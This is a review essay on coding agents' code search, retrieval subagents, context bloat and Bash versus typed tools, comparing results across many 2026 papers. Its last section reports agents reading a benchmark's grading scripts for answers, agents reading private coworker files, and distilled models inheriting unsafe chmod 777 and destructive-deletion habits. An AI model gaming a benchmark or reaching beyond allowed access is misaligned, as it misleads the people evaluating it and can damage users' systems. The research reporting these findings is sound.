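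CodeGrep listed three files, including `related.py`. With that list, the same agent opened `related.py` at its sixth action, used `grep` to find the class definition and made a small edit. It finished in 15 actions and 307,000 tokens, and the patch passed the tests.

Few issues can have gained this much. The 3.2 million tokens also don't count towards the paper's main efficiency figure, which covers only resolved issues.

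### Issues resolved and tokens used

Chen and colleagues tested CodeGrep on the 500 issues of SWE-Bench Verified with a 30-billion-parameter coding agent. They compared it with BM25, which ranks files by the words they share with the issue, and Jina, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. The table includes all three versions of CodeGrep, each trained with a different reward.

| Retriever | Precision | Issues resolved | Tokens per resolved issue |
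|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 129 (25.8%) | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 126 (25.2%) | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 129 (25.8%) | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 2 | 0.589 | 133 (26.6%) | 584,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 1 | 0.641 | 135 (27.0%) | 627,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 3 | 0.677 | 135 (27.0%) | 514,000 |

The gain of six issues is weak evidence that CodeGrep helps. The agent resolved 96 issues both with and without version 3, 39 only with it and 33 only without it. If CodeGrep made no difference, a gap of six or more in either direction would occur by chance more than half the time.

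The token savings are more convincing, although the 19% reduction in the table compares averages over different sets of issues. On the 96 issues resolved both ways, the average fell by 15%, from 525,000 to 448,000 tokens. On the issues that the agent resolved both with and without BM25, it used 39% more tokens with BM25.

Sutawika and colleagues gave two coding agents the files, modules and functions that CodeScout-14B had found. For comparison, they also tested the agents with perfect locations taken from the correct patch.

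| Coding agent | Locations supplied | Issues resolved | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 13.4% | 344,000 |
| 4 billion | CodeScout-14B | 17.2% | 284,000 |
| 4 billion | Perfect | 19.6% | 328,000 |
| 30 billion | None | 45.2% | 1,597,000 |
| 30 billion | CodeScout-14B | 46.0% | 1,512,000 |
| 30 billion | Perfect | 52.0% | 1,359,000 |

The smaller agent resolved 19 more issues with CodeScout's help, while the larger one resolved only four more, probably because it was better at finding the code on its own. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed as many tasks with their search agent as without it but took much less time.

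Even with perfect locations, the 30-billion-parameter agent failed on almost half the issues. *Beyond Localization* (2026) reports a similar limit for three other repair systems on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. With perfect locations, they resolved 121, 129 and 117 issues, up from 84, 88 and 98. The extra information also caused the systems to fail on some issues they had previously resolved.

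### The claimed precision threshold

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps only above a precision threshold somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68. They base this on three retrievers: BM25 did harm, Jina was roughly neutral and version 3 of CodeGrep saved tokens.

The other two versions of CodeGrep don't fit a precision threshold well. Version 1 had a precision of 0.641 and saved less than 1% of tokens, while Jina saved 7% with a precision of 0.445. The threshold could be above 0.641, but then only one of the five retrievers exceeded it. I would treat the threshold as a guess.

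The retrievers differed in the number of files they supplied as well as in precision. BM25 and Jina normally supplied two files per issue, more than CodeGrep's average. The precision figures come from a separate internal set of issues, so they may not hold for SWE-Bench Verified.

Other evidence suggests that imprecise results can be harmless. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used an untrained search agent that returns a diagnosis with each location. As a control, they gave coding agents a location and diagnosis from a different, randomly chosen issue. The agents did about as well as with no help, perhaps because the material was obviously irrelevant. BM25's mistakes are more plausible because the files it picks share words with the issue.

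### FastContext

Zhang and colleagues trained search agents of 4 and 30 billion parameters, each with three tools for reading files, matching file names and searching text. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 2,954 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6. About a third of the examples trained the models to search broadly in the first turn with several parallel searches, a third were complete rollouts, and a third trained the models to select narrow line ranges from files they had already retrieved.

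The 4-billion-parameter model then went through reinforcement learning on 400 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. Its reward was the sum of F1 scores for files and lines, plus a bonus for making four to six calls in parallel, minus a penalty for malformed answers or too many parallel calls.

On SWE-Bench Verified, fine-tuning raised this model's file-level F1 from 62.6% to 70.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 71.5%. Function-level F1 barely changed. Function-level recall rose from 47% to 68% over all of training, but precision fell from 37% to 33%.

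The paper's headline figures are a gain of up to 5.5 percentage points in issues resolved, from 46.0% to 51.5% of 200 SWE-bench Pro issues, and a reduction of up to 60% in the main agent's tokens on SWE-QA, a set of questions about code that requires no patch. In both cases GPT-5.4 did its own exploring in a separate context, rather than handing it to a small trained model.

The next table shows the results with the 4-billion-parameter search agent after reinforcement learning. The token changes cover only the main agent, and GPT-5.4 graded the SWE-QA answers.

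| Main agent | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-QA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% to 74.7%, tokens −26% | 46.0% to 48.5%, tokens −14% | 81.3 to 82.0, tokens −50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3% to 73.7%, tokens −22% | 17.5% to 22.5%, tokens −18% | 72.7 to 73.5, tokens −25% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.3% to 78.3%, tokens −11% | 31.0% to 33.5%, tokens −9% | 71.6 to 72.6, tokens −26% |

On the two sets of GitHub issues, the gains range from 4 to 10 issues. Any one of them could be luck, but all nine scores rose, which is encouraging.

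Much of the token saving comes from shifting tokens from GPT-5.4 to the search agent. Over the 300 Multilingual issues, GPT-5.4 called the search agent 162 times. The search agent processed 22.6 million tokens, or about 139,000 per call, counting its context again at each turn. Including these tokens reduces the saving from 26% to about 10%. The cost still fell by 24%, from $282 to $213, because the small model's tokens are much cheaper.

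### How much comes from the instructions

Besides introducing FastContext, the prompts for GPT-5.4 on GitHub issues tell the agent to read at most 80 lines at a time, cut search output with `head -n 80`, avoid rereading code and run several checks before submitting. Zhang and colleagues print the prompts only for runs with FastContext, so it is unclear whether the comparison runs had the same instructions. If they didn't, some of the improvement may come from these instructions rather than FastContext.

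In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) measured the effect of instructions directly. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol, a large OpenAI model, untrained subagents of 27 and 2 billion parameters for finding code and running tests. They also gave it a short instruction to delegate this work, make the code changes itself and check any fact its fix depended on. Across three sets of coding tasks, the large model cost between 33% and 53% as much as it did alone, and the number of tasks solved changed by at most one per set.

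On DeepSWE, the hardest set, the instruction alone cut the cost to 60%, even when the subagents also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol. Small subagents cut it to about a third. Without the instruction, the 2-billion-parameter subagent reduced tasks solved from 29 to 22 out of 50. On its own, that small model solved none of the 30 DeepSWE tasks it tried.

A search agent may therefore not need special training if a strong main agent gives it narrow jobs and checks the results. This is less likely to work with a weak main agent, which may not notice a bad report.

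Delegation doesn't always keep much tool output out of the main agent's context. In this comparison, the amount reaching GPT-6.1-Sol on DeepSWE fell by only 11% to 12%. Claude Code, which Gu and Lin built on, already used subagents by default, so most of the saving came from running them on a cheaper model.

### Training the search agent

Delegating search protects the main agent during use, but the search agent still has to read the output of its own searches. During training, an overbroad search can therefore fill its context and spoil its rollouts. In early experiments, CodeScout-14B's reward collapsed late in training, and Pan and colleagues also had trouble keeping their runs stable.

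The narrower task does help in some ways. The search agent only needs to read files, its rollouts can be short, and its reward can be computed without running tests. If it fails after deployment, the main agent can fall back on its own searches.

Zhang and colleagues report that reward rose during reinforcement learning and training didn't collapse, but they started from a fine-tuned model, so their result doesn't show whether the agent could have learned without that fine-tuning. Their reward also doesn't depend on how much text the agent reads, and the description of the file-reading tool recommends reading whole files.

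### Wrong and missing locations

A main agent that relies on an incomplete list of files may stop searching too soon. On average, CodeGrep's version 3 missed more than half the relevant files in the internal test set. The main agent can find the missed files only if it keeps searching.

When GPT-5.4 works on GitHub issues with FastContext, its prompt instructs it to trust the list FastContext returns and not to repeat broad searches, though it may query FastContext again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a list missing the relevant tests, callers or configuration files can lead to an incorrect fix.

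On one issue in Hugo, a website generator, FastContext returned many irrelevant paths before the useful ones, and GPT-5.4 then checked the repository extensively itself. It fixed the bug, but used 170 read and search commands and 3.6 million tokens, compared with 83 commands and 2.0 million tokens without FastContext.

Tamoyan and colleagues provide the best evidence that poor results can mislead. GPT-5.2 scored each diagnosis out of 5 by comparing it with the correct patch. With one 480-billion-parameter coding agent, diagnoses that scored at least 4 raised the share of issues resolved from 74.8% to 80.4%, while lower-scoring ones reduced it from 38.5% to 31.3%. The drop supports Pan and colleagues' decision to leave out summaries, although good diagnoses did help. In a separate test with a smaller coding agent, removing the suggested solution hurt more than removing any other part of the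 diagnosis.

Missing relevant lines may matter even when the search agent names exactly the right files, as it did in 371 cases. Coding agents resolved the issue in 82.5% of these cases when the search agent's line ranges covered every edit in the correct patch, and in 59.9% when they didn't. Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since a fix spread over many places is harder to locate and to write.

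## How general-purpose frontier models behave with an open shell

Large general-purpose models also run overbroad commands, but in most tests this raises the cost of running them without lowering their success rate. They usually have much larger contexts than the Wikipedia agent, and the software around them often caps output or trims old results. Their developers publish little about how they trained them, so tests of the finished models can show whether a failure persists but not whether reinforcement learning caused it.

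### How much irrelevant code they read

*ContextBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring excess retrieval in large models. Experts marked the code needed to resolve 1,136 GitHub issues, an average of about 460 lines across four files per issue. Software then recorded which code each agent looked at. Precision and recall in the table refer to that code, rather than the code the agent submitted. All five agents ran on GPT-5 and tried the same 500 issues. The first, mini-SWE-agent, has only a Bash shell.

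| Agent | File precision | File recall | Line precision | Line recall | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 49.0% |
| Agentless | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 45.2% |
| Prometheus | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 51.2% |

With Bash alone, about 70% of the lines GPT-5 read were outside the code that experts had marked. Some of that extra reading was unavoidable, because the experts worked backwards from the correct patch and removed everything they could, while an agent has to read some irrelevant code to find out that it is irrelevant.

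The open shell doesn't seem to be the main cause. The agents with more elaborate designs chose files less precisely, and three of the four also read a smaller share of relevant lines. More precise reading didn't always lead to more fixes, since Prometheus had the lowest file precision and resolved the most issues.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 also favoured recall over precision when they ran in mini-SWE-agent. Agents often looked at relevant code but didn't use it in the patch, much like the small localization agents that saw the right function but didn't submit it.

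In one example from *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), a newer model, GPT-5.5, ran a plainly overbroad command while working on a Django issue in OpenAI's Codex coding agent. It searched for a broad set of keywords and matched unrelated test data. Codex cut off the output at its limit of about 40,000 characters, which is roughly 10,000 tokens, or about 60% of the Wikipedia agent's entire context. In a run with a different tool, the same model searched more narrowly and got back 1,514 characters. It fixed the bug in both runs.

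Outputs that long were rare. On GitHub issues, GPT-5.5's median output was about 1,700 characters, but with Codex's normal tools at least 1% of outputs reached the limit.

### Bash alone compared with fixed tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office work. The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company, and the study used 174 of its tasks, such as screening CVs against hiring requirements. The second, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The agents had either Bash alone or a catalogue of typed tools, each for one defined job, such as reading a spreadsheet or sending a message. Scores include partial credit, and tokens and costs are averages per task.

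| Benchmark and model | Score: typed tools | Score: Bash | Tokens: typed tools | Tokens: Bash | Cost: typed tools | Cost: Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% | 945,000 | 264,000 | $1.20 | $0.37 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 465,000 | 377,000 | $0.66 | $0.56 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% | 397,000 | 215,000 | $0.73 | $0.48 |
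| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 44.6% | 328,000 | 176,000 | $0.52 | $0.40 |

Bash did better and cost less in all four comparisons. It also put less tool text into the context. On TheAgentCompany, calls and their results took a median of 9,000 tokens per task with Bash, compared with 19,600 with typed tools. More than half of the Bash calls there contained a pipe, so the models often filtered or rearranged data before printing it. The token counts are medians, though, so an occasional enormous output would not show up in them.

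The size of Bash's lead on TheAgentCompany may partly reflect the quality of the typed tools. Mak and colleagues wrote all 60, and the shell could reach functions that the tools didn't cover. On APEX-Agents, where the tools came with the benchmark, Bash led by only 5 to 7 points. Agents with both Bash and typed tools did not perform detectably better than agents with Bash alone.

Yang and colleagues found almost no difference in success. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 100 GitHub issues and 93 computing tasks, with three runs of each. The agents had one of three sets of tools:

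- Each product's normal tools, including a shell.
- Bash and tools for reading and searching files, but no editing tools. This set is called "bash only", although it isn't quite that.
- One tool that runs Python or Bash code in a session that persists between calls.

For each model and type of task, the single tool's success rate was within three percentage points of that of the cheaper of the other two sets. Costs varied more. On GitHub issues, compared with its normal tools, GPT-5.5 cost about 5% more with the "bash only" set and 20% less with the single tool. Its scripts often combined several lookups and trimmed the results before printing them. The 99th percentile of output length fell from Codex's 40,000-character limit to about 16,700 characters.

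That single tool can run anything Bash can, so the saving didn't come from restricting the model's commands. On the same issues, Sonnet 4.6 instead cost 14% more with the single tool, though that difference could be chance.

Open-weight models vary much more in how well they work with only a shell. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared Bash alone with a full set of tools that included Bash. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the average cost per task in brackets.

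| Model | SWE-Bench Verified: full tools | SWE-Bench Verified: Bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1: full tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1: Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
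| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

Within the Nemotron family, larger models handled Bash alone better. Size doesn't explain why the Mistral model, the best of the four on GitHub issues with full tools, lost 23 points without them. About a third of its Bash-only runs on those issues ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1% with full tools.

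The smallest Nemotron model had a more basic problem. In 66% of its Bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench, it tried to call a tool it didn't have, which ended the run. Its cost per task was low mostly because these runs stopped early. Neither model's problem seems to come from commands that printed too much.

A full context can still end a large model's run if the software doesn't manage it. When Fan and colleagues kept the whole history in a 32,000-token window, an average of 79% of runs on GitHub issues overflowed, even though the software limited each tool result to 24,000 characters. With a 128,000-token window, the average was 9%. In the smaller window, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of issues with the whole history and 58.4% when the software summarised older parts. The agents in these tests had the full set of tools, so the shell wasn't the only source of the text in their context.

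*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), a developer's account, also favours a shell. It reports that an agent with little more than Bash did as well as, or better than, one with separate tools for reading, editing and searching, but it gives no figures. The developer had previously advised against using the shell for such work, partly because a careless command could fill the context with output. The developer still sees that risk in a bare shell, but now relies on the surrounding software to truncate large results and give the agent instructions for requesting less.

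### Running out of turns

Sutawika and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only six turns, to save money. The models often used up their turns without submitting an answer, even though the prompt stated a turn limit. The same problem led to CodeScout-14B's collapse late in training.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | With a reminder | SWE-Bench Pro | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.20% | 78.18% | 0% | 61.18% |
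| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80% | 82.01% | 0% | 64.75% |

The scores are file-level F1. The reminder was a message before the last turn asking for a final answer. Without the reminder, each model's precision on SWE-Bench Verified equaled its recall. This would happen if GPT-5 had submitted answers for only 16 of the 500 issues and Sonnet 4.5 for only four, and every answer had listed exactly the right files.

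More capable models aren't necessarily better at stopping in time. In preliminary tests, the older GPT-4o didn't have this problem. Six turns is a tight limit for models that usually work on longer tasks; Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps. The near-zero scores therefore show that the models budgeted their turns poorly under an unusual limit.

With the reminder, Sonnet 4.5 in the terminal had a large lead over RepoNavigator's `jump` tool only in finding functions. In finding files, the difference was small (82.0% compared with 79.9%).

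### Repeated reads and detours

Large models also reread files. In tests reported in *CORVUS* (2026), 834 of Claude Sonnet 4's 3,207 file reads, or 26%, were duplicates. Some were sensible, such as those checking that an edit had worked, but every duplicate added another copy of the file to the context.

Exact repeats were much rarer in the Bash runs by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On TheAgentCompany, they made up 0.3% of calls, compared with 16.2% for typed tools. Counting only exact repeats understates repetition in the shell, because an agent can read the same file again with a slightly different command or put several repeated operations in one call.

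*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' runs with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models. It used a language model to mark text that could be removed without losing useful work, which came to about 18% of output tokens. For almost all the models, most of the waste came from detours, meaning exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

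That figure covers only what the models wrote. A 12-token search that prints 10,000 irrelevant tokens would add at most 12 tokens to the measured waste, so the study can't show whether newer models write fewer overbroad commands.

The same study found that some apparent carelessness came from the software. Three of the coding agents tested with Kimi-K3 started the shell in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries. After internet access was cut off, agents often kept trying to install packages they could no longer download.

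### Excess context caused by instructions

In July 2026, GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* described a code review agent that read too much because of its instructions. GitHub had replaced the agent's custom search tools with `grep`, `glob` and `view`, which its command-line coding assistant already used. In offline tests, reviews became more expensive and contained fewer useful comments.

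The agent searched broadly, guessed file paths, read large amounts of code and then searched for more. That can make sense for an assistant that needs to understand a whole repository, but a reviewer already has the changed lines and usually needs to check only specific things, such as whether other code relies on a function's old behaviour.

GitHub kept the agent's tools but rewrote its instructions. The agent now starts from the changed lines, narrows the search with `grep` and `glob`, and opens a file only when it knows which part it needs. If a search fails, it tries one simpler version. If a path is wrong, it looks for the right one with `glob` instead of guessing again.

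The agent made about as many tool calls as before, but more of them found relevant code. In production, the average review cost about 20% less than in a control group, with no drop in quality serious enough to stop the release. GitHub doesn't publish the underlying numbers. Similar instructions didn't bring the same gains in the command-line assistant, whose tasks often have no obvious starting point.

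Training is therefore not the only possible cause of excess context. These tools are narrower than an open shell, but a shell agent with the same broad instructions could easily make the same mistake.

The way software delivers search results can matter even more. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) asked agents 116 questions about long conversation histories. GPT-5.4 in Codex answered 93.1% correctly when `grep` results came back directly, but only 55.2% when the software saved them to a file that the agent had to open or search. This was the largest drop among the combinations of model and software they tested. Saving results to a file keeps the output of a broad search out of the context, but the agent then has to find the evidence again in the file.

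### Commands that change or access too much

A command can also be too broad in what it changes or accesses, even if it prints very little. For example, `chmod -R 777 .` lets every user of the computer read, change and run everything in the current folder. It normally prints nothing, so an output cap wouldn't help. While developing their tests, Mak and colleagues saw agents with shell access take answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read files about simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the coworkers' information before the reported runs. They don't say how often the agents did this, and because they tested finished models, their observations don't show that reinforcement learning caused the behavior.

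Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on unsafe habits. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, taught one 8-billion-parameter model to use `chmod 777`, then trained a second on its output after replacing every such setting with a safer one. The second model still chose the unsafe setting first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did. This result came from a single run, and Dang and colleagues don't base their claim on it. Their stronger evidence comes from a simulated environment with fixed tools and no shell, where they trained a model on filtered output from a teacher that favoured deletion. That model irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for one whose teacher had learned reversible actions. None of these experiments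 used reinforcement learning.
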